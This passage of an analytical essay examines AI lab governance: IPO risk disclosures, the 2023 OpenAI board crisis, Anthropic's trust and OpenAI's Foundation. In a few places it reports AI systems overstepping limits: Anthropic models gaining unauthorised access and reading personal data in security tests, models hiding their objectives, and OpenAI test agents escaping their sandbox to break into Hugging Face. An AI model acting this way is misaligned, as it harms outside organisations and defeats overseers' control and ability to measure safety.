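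*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) takes a bleaker view of investors in general. It argues that investors can price in risk but more often reward speed, and that money already committed to computing power keeps labs from slowing down. The paper doesn't test these claims against share prices or votes, but the records of the largest asset managers give little reason to doubt them.

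### When disclosure discourages hiding a risk

A listed lab that hides a serious danger may have to pay its shareholders if the truth comes out. Buyers in an offering can sue over an important false statement or omission in the offering documents without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, shareholders generally have to show that the company knew it was misleading them or was extremely reckless.

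A company can mislead investors by describing a danger as merely possible when it has already occurred. In 2018 Google found that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but did not disclose it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. After The Wall Street Journal revealed the fault, Alphabet's share price fell and investors sued. The federal appeals court whose territory includes Anthropic's headquarters let the main claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

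Anthropic's prospectus describes past incidents as well as possible risks. Four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic had already made these incidents public, so securities rules did not bring them to light, but omitting them from the prospectus would have been legally dangerous.

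The filing also says models' abilities may advance faster than the company can develop safety measures for them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a warning that models have become better at hiding their objectives, which could make their safety harder to measure. Another passage says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Investors can quote these statements back to Anthropic if it later acts as though the risks were small.

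Listing also gives employees more legal protection, because federal law bars listed companies from retaliating against staff who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An engineer who believes the company has misled investors about a model's behaviour can use that protection, even if the engineer cares mainly about the public.

### When disclosure encourages vagueness

Fear of lawsuits can also make a lab say less, or say so much that readers can't tell what matters. Anthropic's section on risks runs to 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600. Lawyers have good reason to add another warning, because an extra paragraph takes little work and might defeat a claim. But when human extinction appears in the same long list as competition and taxes, readers learn little about how likely the company thinks extinction is.

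Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus covers harm to outsiders only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. This is largely because American securities law requires companies to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor. He found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the risks to everyone else. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report at least every two years on how they serve the public, but he says Anthropic's reports describe its efforts more than its results.

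Anthropic also warns that people could use its public statements about AI risk against it in court. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise researchers not to write down that a model has, say, a 5% chance of causing a disaster, because after an accident the note would show that the company knew of the risk. If researchers take that advice, managers lose information they need to decide whether to wait. A lab can reduce this problem by having researchers record their estimates routinely, so that one alarming number is less likely to look like something the company hid.

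Mowshowitz sees signs of restraint in the filing's language, complaining that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem. Dario Amodei was much more emphatic on the day of the listing, when he said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, as NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports. American courts usually treat statements that general as too vague for investors to rely on. A lab therefore takes less legal risk by praising its own caution than by publishing a specific safety promise it might break.

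Disclosures would be harder to keep vague if they included specific figures. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that labs publish how many important decisions somebody challenged, how many changed as a result, and how long the checks took. Shareholders could compare these figures from year to year and ask why the number of changed decisions had fallen. They would have to interpret that number carefully, because a lab could raise it by challenging trivial decisions.

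## The attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back. No court overruled the directors, and no investor had the power to, so the episode is a good test of how well legal power protects a board from people with other kinds of leverage.

### Who had power over the board

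A nonprofit controlled the company that ran OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors apparently had no duty except to carry out the nonprofit's mission. Investors received a written warning that they could lose all their money and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit company but couldn't elect or remove a director. One of its executives, Michael Wetter, testified that it had "zero voting rights", according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Microsoft did have a veto over "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change in the company's structure. These needed the approval of partners who had contributed most of the money, and in 2019 Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. But the board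 could dismiss Altman without asking anyone, as Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

Microsoft influenced OpenAI before the crisis without using a vote. Mira Murati, who later became chief technology officer, wrote in her notes that the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman called this goal important for keeping Microsoft's investments coming, and OpenAI enlarged its sales operation to meet it. This resembles the pressure Weiss describes, although the testimony is about a sales target rather than a safety test.

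| Group | Legal power over the dismissal | Other leverage |
|---|---|---|
| The board's majority | Could dismiss the chief executive and appoint another | Very little |
| Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman | Two of the six board votes | The loyalty of many employees |
| Microsoft | None | Supplied money and computing power, and could hire the staff |
| Venture investors | None | Could cancel a share sale, back a new company or threaten to sue |
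| Employees | None | Could resign together |

### Why the board acted

Four directors wanted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Their public statement said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

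In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession, leaving six. Sutskever's vote was essential, because the board would have split three to three if he had sided with Altman and Brockman.

At the independent directors' request, Ilya Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, she testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

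Toner told the jury that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman denied in court being dishonest. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them.

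Some of these complaints concerned safety. Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, and McCauley found it "extremely concerning" that the company could make a major release without the board's knowledge. Altman called the launch a research preview that used existing technology. Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Sutskever's memo also discussed that episode, but he admitted in his deposition that he had relied on Murati's account and didn't know whether the review had taken place.

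The directors' main complaint was that they couldn't trust their chief executive; they were not voting on whether a particular model was too dangerous. Their complaint still matters for safety, because a board that gets unreliable information can't judge whether a release is safe. In March 2024, a law firm that OpenAI's new board had hired to investigate found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have had other motives, including simply disliking Altman.

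Sutskever now thinks the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced. He never spoke to several of the people his memo named as witnesses. He also had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

### From Friday to Tuesday

The board told Murati on Thursday night that she would become interim chief executive. On Friday she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon that he was being dismissed. They also removed Brockman, OpenAI's president, as board chair, and he quit the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, then head of research, and a few other researchers had resigned by that night. Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI under Murati.

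Nadella and the venture investors spent the weekend privately trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. They planned to register it as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

OpenAI's own executives also pressed the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them, whom Sutskever identified as Toner, replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That may well have been a correct reading of the nonprofit's purpose, which was to make AI safe and beneficial, not to preserve a business. But the reply gave employees, whose jobs and savings depended on that business, little reason to support the board.

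The directors briefly looked for another way to keep OpenAI running. Sutskever testified that they discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of the combined company. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it that weekend. Sutskever said Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended very quickly. He opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were much more open to it.

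On Sunday Murati told a director that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, partly because he had taken the dangers of AI seriously. Later that night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft.

The employees' letter came on Monday. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, or about 91%, signed it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. They demanded that every director resign and that Altman return. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes their warning that they otherwise "may choose to" leave for Microsoft. They added that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Murati and Sutskever both signed, which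 meant Sutskever was calling for his own resignation from the board.

Investors had several ways to add to the pressure. Some considered valuing their OpenAI shares at zero, which would have made it harder for the company to raise money. Someone at a venture fund threatened legal action within a day but didn't say what kind, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023) says she understood that a venture firm, which she doesn't name, also helped draft the employees' letter.

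Thrive Capital had the most direct financial influence over the staff. It was leading a tender offer for employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close in early December. Thrive had not yet sent the money and would proceed only if Altman came back. The sale went ahead in early 2024.

By Tuesday Altman was discussing possible directors by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. GeekWire calls this "something closer to a shadow veto". It also reports Nadella's 2026 testimony that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

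Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was too unpredictable to be a director, but Altman accepted Summers, who joined the board. Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct and gave up his board seat for the time being. That night OpenAI announced his return.

The nonprofit still had its legal powers when the directors gave in. They could have kept Shear as chief executive and refused to resign, but they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no employees.

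### Three explanations for the reversal

One explanation is that employees were protecting their money. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, including replacements for unvested equity, or an average of more than $32 million for each of the 770 employees. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion. With this much money at stake, many employees could have wanted Altman back whatever they thought of him.

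The best test of this explanation would compare employees who had a lot to sell in the tender offer with those who had nothing, but no such figures are public. Still, the number of signatures limits how much the two groups could have differed. Suppose a third of the staff, about 257 people, had nothing to sell. Even if all 70 or so employees who didn't sign were in that group, about 73% of the group would still have signed. The tender offer alone therefore can't explain the revolt, although newer employees also had unvested equity to protect.

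The financial explanation does not fit Sutskever's conduct well. He owned a large stake, which he valued at about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He still voted to dismiss Altman, and later testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. He said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

Another explanation is that employees trusted Altman and distrusted a decision that nobody had explained to them. The order of events supports this. Pachocki and other researchers quit on Friday, before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

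The board made things worse by saying little about why it had dismissed Altman. Even Nadella said he never got a specific reason. Meanwhile, McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". Employees were therefore hearing a detailed story from Altman and Brockman but almost nothing from the board.

Publishing Sutskever's memo that weekend would have tested whether employees signed because the dismissal had not been explained. If they had read it and signed anyway, loyalty or money would have been the more likely cause. The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people trusted Altman, since Murati signed after supplying much of the evidence against him. Some employees also felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech, which cites a Business Insider report.

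The remaining explanation is that Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. Hundreds of people can't normally move to one new employer within days and carry on with the same work, but Microsoft had the computers they needed and rights to much of OpenAI's technology. Salesforce also offered to match the pay of researchers who resigned, but it couldn't offer them the same computers and technology rights.

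The offer can't have started the revolt, however. Nadella testified that he made it because employees were already planning to leave, according to California Insider. He also acted quickly to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a competitor, as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports.

Many employees didn't want to work for Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that they thought it slow and bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving. According to Best of AI, some also doubted that Microsoft would match their equity. One former employee called the threat to quit a bluff. On Monday, a person close to the negotiations told The Irish Times that the directors were prepared to test whether staff would quit. To judge how much Microsoft's offer mattered,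 one would need to know what changed the directors' minds by Tuesday and whether they would have expected a mass resignation without the offer.

The evidence fits a combination of the three explanations. Loyalty and anger probably started the revolt, since people were resigning before they knew where they would go. Money helps explain why it spread so widely and why investors encouraged it. Microsoft's offer probably made it much riskier for the board to wait, even if most employees hoped never to accept it. The record is too limited to establish which mattered most, so it supports the "superstakeholder" argument only in part.

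The revolt also gained support as it grew. Once most of their colleagues had signed, even employees who doubted Altman had good reason to sign, because an OpenAI with 70 people left would have been a poor place to work and its shares might have been worthless. The 91% figure is therefore a much better measure of how strong the threat looked than of what employees thought about Altman or about safety.

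### Who left the board and what happened to safety oversight

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Summers took the third seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023) reported that neither Microsoft nor any other investor was expected to get a seat when the board grew. Microsoft got only a board observer.

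Changes to the board's membership mattered more than changes to investors' rights. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in March 2024. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety. According to GeekWire, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety had been the problem, and that he wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

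Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In 2024 the company disbanded two teams that worked on the risks of very advanced AI: the Superalignment team, which studied how to keep such systems under human control, and Campbell's own team, which prepared for their arrival. OpenAI let members of her team look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about.

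Jesse Fried told Gioino that the directors had achieved "the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". He points out that Altman is still in charge, while leading researchers who worried about safety have gone. The dismissal probably sped up some departures, but it is hard to blame it for all of them. Sutskever, who left in May 2024, testified that he did so because he had a new research idea better suited to a new company. OpenAI might also have closed the two teams even if the board had never acted because, according to Campbell, the company had been moving from research towards products for years.

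OpenAI has also added a formal check since 2023. In May 2024 the board created a safety and security committee, which at first included Altman. He left that September, and the committee gained the power to delay a release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit company's. Directors can now hold back a model without dismissing the chief executive, as long as the company tells them about the model in time.

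## Trusts and foundations that can overrule investors

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman were mission guardians, people who can put a company's purpose ahead of investors' returns and who hold that power only to serve the stated purpose. A founder with extra votes can also put the purpose first, but is free to use those votes for any other end.

Fried and Reiter trace the idea of letting a trust or foundation overrule investors to three beliefs: that a company should serve society as well as its shareholders, staff and suppliers; that directors appointed by investors can't be trusted to do this; and that a few people who answer to nobody else can represent society. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on these beliefs, but Anthropic relies on a trust with no financial stake in the company, while OpenAI relies on a foundation with an enormous stake.

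### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, an arrangement under Delaware law in which trustees serve an aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as the company's, to responsibly balance shareholders' returns against the public's interests. The trustees must see that Anthropic does this, so they can't ignore the returns.

The trust elects its directors through its Class T stock. According to loops, it owned 1,000 of these shares until Anthropic combined them into one in September 2026. In 2023 Anthropic planned to gradually increase the number of seats the trust fills, so that the company could correct mistakes in an untested structure. According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026, several months before the listing. The trust kept this right after the listing.

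Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal, so a trustee who wants to stay needs the support of the other trustees. Neither shareholders nor managers can vote a trustee out.

Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original five trustees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the other current trustees as Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. The founding group included Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on controlling advanced AI, and none of the current four has a similar background. Mowshowitz complains that the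 trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety, which is a fair description of the trustees' careers. Trustees choose directors and don't test models, so experience of running institutions may serve them well, but they also have to recognise when a director is wrong about a danger.

The fifth seat has been empty since August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Other trustees own no shares, but the prospect of a similar job may give them a reason to stay on good terms with the company's managers. Nobody has shown that such a prospect affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee.

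The trustees' right to advance notice gives them no veto. Accounts of the trust sometimes exaggerate its power, as when Bilanz describes it as able to block important company decisions. To stop a decision, the trustees would have to act through the directors they elected, as loops explains. Those directors owe duties to the company and can refuse, in which case the trustees' main remedy is to replace them.

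According to Rijo, Anthropic's stock market filing included the trust agreement, the agreement among the founders, the bylaws, and contracts with investors and other stockholders. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with the trustees' comments on the company's record, and Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year. Outsiders can read the rules in the filing, but they still see little of the advice the trustees give in private.

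### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic put its charitable money in its Public Benefit Fund, which the trust does not control. The fund's shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Kahn reports that the fund will donate to charities and may also help people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to automation.

The fund is a subsidiary, so Anthropic controls it. Delaware law generally bars a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls, so the fund probably adds no votes to either side of a dispute. Rijo also found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. Giving shares to good causes hasn't created another independent check on Anthropic's management.

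### The OpenAI Foundation

The nonprofit that founded OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can overrule the company's investors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, and the Foundation received about 26% of the shares. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, values that stake at close to $200 billion.

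The Foundation holds special Class N shares that let its board appoint every director of the business, regardless of the size of its stake. Anthropic's Class N shares, by contrast, are nonvoting. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's power to remove directors as exclusive too, but the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) uses the word "sole" only for appointments. Even if investors can also remove a director, the Foundation chooses the replacement.

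The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted certain terms. Under the California agreement, the business needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated purpose, sell the company or create most new classes of shares that can vote on directors. OpenAI would therefore need the Foundation's consent to give Altman a control share like the one Anthropic's founders have.

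Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. The strongest term replaces that duty on "safety and security issues", where OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If delaying a dangerous model would cost shareholders $10 billion, the directors may not count that loss as a reason to release it.

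A director could still argue for the release by saying that the lost revenue would weaken OpenAI and leave the field to a less careful competitor, which would be bad for humanity. Founders use the same argument when they favour speed on safety grounds, and the duty doesn't rule it out. Much also depends on which decisions count as "safety issues". Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

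The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power of any trust or foundation body overseeing a frontier lab. A contract effectively gives it the right to approve or reject the company's actions on safety and security. It can require extra precautions or halt a release, even if the model's risk falls within the company's own thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and board committees, and receives the same information as the directors.

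The OpenAI Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new purpose or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar promise to notify Delaware in advance. The notice requirement doesn't give California a veto, but the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and take a dispute to court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement by itself. The Foundation's board may still choose to give up its Class N shares.

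| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | None | Close to $200 billion |
| Directors it appoints | Four of seven, one of them subject to a check | All of them |
| Who picks the guardians | The trustees | The Foundation's directors |
| Power over a release | Mainly through the directors it elects | Its committee can halt one |
| Duty on safety matters | Balance the mission and shareholders' returns | Consider only the mission |
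| Outside enforcement | Holders of at least 10% of the relevant shares for a year | California's attorney general |

### How OpenAI's guardians have used their power

When the attorneys general announced the terms, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But the 2023 dismissal was surely a failed attempt to do so.

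Better evidence against Weissman came out in the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a release. He said its requests for more information had held up a model on many other occasions, and nobody had pushed back. These interventions are small compared with firing a chief executive, and OpenAI hasn't said when or why they happened. But they are rare evidence that guardians have slowed releases at a frontier lab, and the committee did so without a public fight.

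Not For Private Gain doubts that the oversight is independent enough. Except for Kolter, the Foundation and the business have the same directors, so most of the Foundation's directors are supervising themselves. The terms required at least one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. Ten months later, OpenAI had not named one, but it had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The Foundation also had no chief executive, and the coalition found no sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the business.

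The problem became clear in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

The committee's power to halt a release couldn't have prevented the damage, because the agents caused it before OpenAI released the models. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, but its members work part-time, and it isn't public whether anyone had told them about the earlier escapes. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. Not For Private Gain is a committed critic of OpenAI, and much of its case rests on what the company hasn't disclosed, so that case is better evidence of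 poor transparency than of a passive committee.

### The argument that guardians will do too little

The law professor Roberto Tallarita wrote in December 2023 that because AI labs need so much cash, "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Fried and Reiter call this the standard critique of guardians, and combine it with related work by other scholars. It runs roughly as follows:

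1. Nobody can measure a benefit to humanity in the way that accountants measure profit, so a company can't reward guardians for achieving it.
2. Investors, corporate partners, founders and employees with shares all have strong reasons to press for growth.
3. The company can't survive without these people, and the guardians know it.
4. The guardians will therefore give way whenever a conflict becomes expensive.

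Fried and Reiter also quote Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who call such directors' influence "largely symbolic" because the directors usually lack shareholder backing or financial leverage.

OpenAI's restructuring fits this critique. The original nonprofit could in principle have collected all the profits above the investors' caps. In 2025 it gave up the caps in exchange for ordinary shares, at a time when $20 billion of SoftBank's money depended on such a change. The nonprofit may have thought that a large stake in a richer company was worth more to its mission, but an organization giving in to financial pressure would offer the same reason.

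However, the critique's last step is too strong. Guardians don't always give way, as the 2023 dismissal and Kolter's delays show, and not every conflict threatens a company's survival. A lab with plenty of cash can withstand a delay of a few weeks, so guardians who ask for one may never face the resistance that a longer pause would meet.

It's also hard to tell a weak guardian from one who has no need to act. The public would see no conflict if Anthropic's trustees chose careful directors who then hired careful managers, or if the trustees approved everything. A fair test needs a case in which the guardians wanted something costly that management did not want.

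### Ben & Jerry's and the danger of doing too much

Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may do too much. Investors can't replace them, and nobody pays them to serve the mission well, so they may harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this combination "Ben & Jerry's risk".

The name comes from Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought in 2000. As part of the deal, Unilever agreed that nine of the 11 board seats would go to independent directors who chose one another. These directors were responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive.

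Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever kept their arguments private for two decades. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. Then, in July 2021, they decided to stop sales in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967, against Unilever's wishes. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the businessman who made and sold its ice cream in Israel.

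Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response, an activist investor got involved, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything he needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories, so the directors' attempt to end some of those sales helped make them permanent. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

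Fried and Reiter argue that the directors had also exceeded their mandate, because the historical mission covered matters such as sustainable farming and was, by its own terms, nonpartisan. The directors claimed that the mission and the brand justified their decision. The paper discloses that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

The harm to investors is harder to measure than the paper's summary implies. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive left. But Unilever's shares fell sharply in January 2022 after it failed to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, which was a far larger matter than the ice cream licence. The permanent sales are much stronger evidence for Fried and Reiter's argument than the fall in the share price.

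Fried and Reiter consider OpenAI's 2023 crisis the second case. It is uncertain whether OpenAI became less safe as a result, and they say only that it "may well" have.

### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk differ

Foundations and trusts control several large companies without this kind of crisis. Fried and Reiter set aside Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia because those companies have no outside investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do, but the guardian's mission and the investors' interests largely align at both companies.

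The Hershey Trust supports a school for children from poor families, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for scientific and humanitarian work. Both get much of their money from the companies they control, so when Hershey sells more chocolate, the school has more to spend. Neither mission requires the company to sell less of its main product, but a trust or foundation overseeing an AI lab may have to hold back the lab's most profitable model.

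In 2002 the Hershey Trust tried to sell the chocolate company in a deal that would also have paid other shareholders a high price. The trust dropped the sale after the town and Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed it. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation overruled the drug company's board and forced out most of its independent directors. The foundation acted for commercial reasons, because the share price had collapsed and it wanted faster change.

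Like these two, OpenAI's Foundation now has a financial stake in the company. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $20 billion that it could otherwise give away. Its directors must disregard this loss when they decide safety matters, but they will still know about it. The stake makes them less likely to wreck the company and more likely to do too little about safety. Fried and Reiter nevertheless think the 2025 restructuring barely reduced the danger of directors doing too much for safety, since investors still can't replace the people in charge.

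### How much three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians can override investors in a sharp conflict. They call the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI "fully insulated" because investors can't dismiss them. Both arrangements broke down, so Fried and Reiter advise investors to be wary of the design and predict that few companies will choose it in the future.

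Two failures out of two show that trusts and foundations with power over investors can fail, but not that they are likely to. If half of all such arrangements eventually failed, two chosen at random would both fail a quarter of the time. If only 22% failed, both would still fail about 5% of the time.

Counting years gives a different impression. Ben & Jerry's guardians served for 21 years before their crisis, and OpenAI's have overseen outside investors for about seven. Together, that is two crises in 28 years, or one every 14 years. Ordinary boards also have destructive fights with their owners and chief executives, so calling this rate high would require comparing it with theirs.

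The two failures also had different causes. Ben & Jerry's directors lost because Unilever had kept control of operations and could make its own arrangement with the licensee. OpenAI's directors had full legal control but lost because the staff could leave. Each group of guardians underestimated the other side's power. Both cases also support Tallarita's view, since the people with the money got most of what they wanted in the end.

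Fried and Reiter also argue that if only one or two labs have guardians, society gains little, because competitors can take up whatever those labs turn down. This argument applies best to a product that any rival could copy within months, and less to a lab that is well ahead or a precaution that regulators might later require of everyone.

### Anthropic's supermajority override

To guard against such failures, Anthropic allowed a supermajority of specified shareholders to change or end its trust's powers. Anthropic called this override a "failsafe" in 2023, while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch".

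Anthropic's advisers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the company learned more and its technology became more dangerous. The advisers defended the supermajority rule as protection for shareholders against the trustees, and called the trust a "modest experiment". Anthropic added that few people get such a design right on the first try.

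Neither account gave the size of the shareholder majority required, which was what most worried Stein-Perlman (2024) in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. If a few large investors could assemble the votes, the trust's majority on the board would give it little power. He was also puzzled by a passage that let the company and some groups of shareholders enforce the trust agreement, because it was unclear what they could make the trustees do.

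An earlier version of Anthropic's charter appears to have set one threshold for overriding the trust at 75% of the votes, rising to 85% in November 2025. Nonvoting preferred shares didn't count, so owners of a smaller percentage of the company could override the trust. If 28% of a company's shares had no vote, for example, 85% of the votes would belong to the owners of about 61% of the company (0.85 × 72%), and owners of just under 11% could block the change. Anthropic's founders, with nearly 10%, would then have needed the support of only a few other shareholders to protect the trust.

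The 85% threshold made the override a weaker threat than Stein-Perlman feared, at least while the founders supported the trust. There was also a second route to an override, which relied on majorities of particular classes of shares. Stein-Perlman was right that outsiders couldn't judge the trust without the full rules, and Anthropic didn't publish the trust agreement until more than two years later.

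The listing changed who can threaten the trust. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. Anthropic's advisers had justified allowing shareholders to override the trust as a way to protect them. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the override now mainly protects the founders and employees.

In a paper published in May 2026, before Anthropic announced the new share structure, Fried and Reiter expected investors to remove trustees who went too far. A pension fund that buys Class A shares today can't count on that, because removing trustees would require the founders' agreement. Stein-Perlman's worry about the trust now applies less to impatient outside investors and more to the people who run the company, whom the trust's directors are supposed to supervise.

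### Why the override weakens the guardian

An override limits the guardians as much as it protects the people who can use it, whoever they are. Suppose a lab is worth $1.5 trillion, and its shareholders would manage to organise an override only if the guardians' decisions cost them more than 10%, or $150 billion. Investors are then more willing to invest, because they know roughly how much they could lose to the guardians. But the guardians also know that they would lose their jobs if they spent more than $150 billion of shareholders' money on safety.

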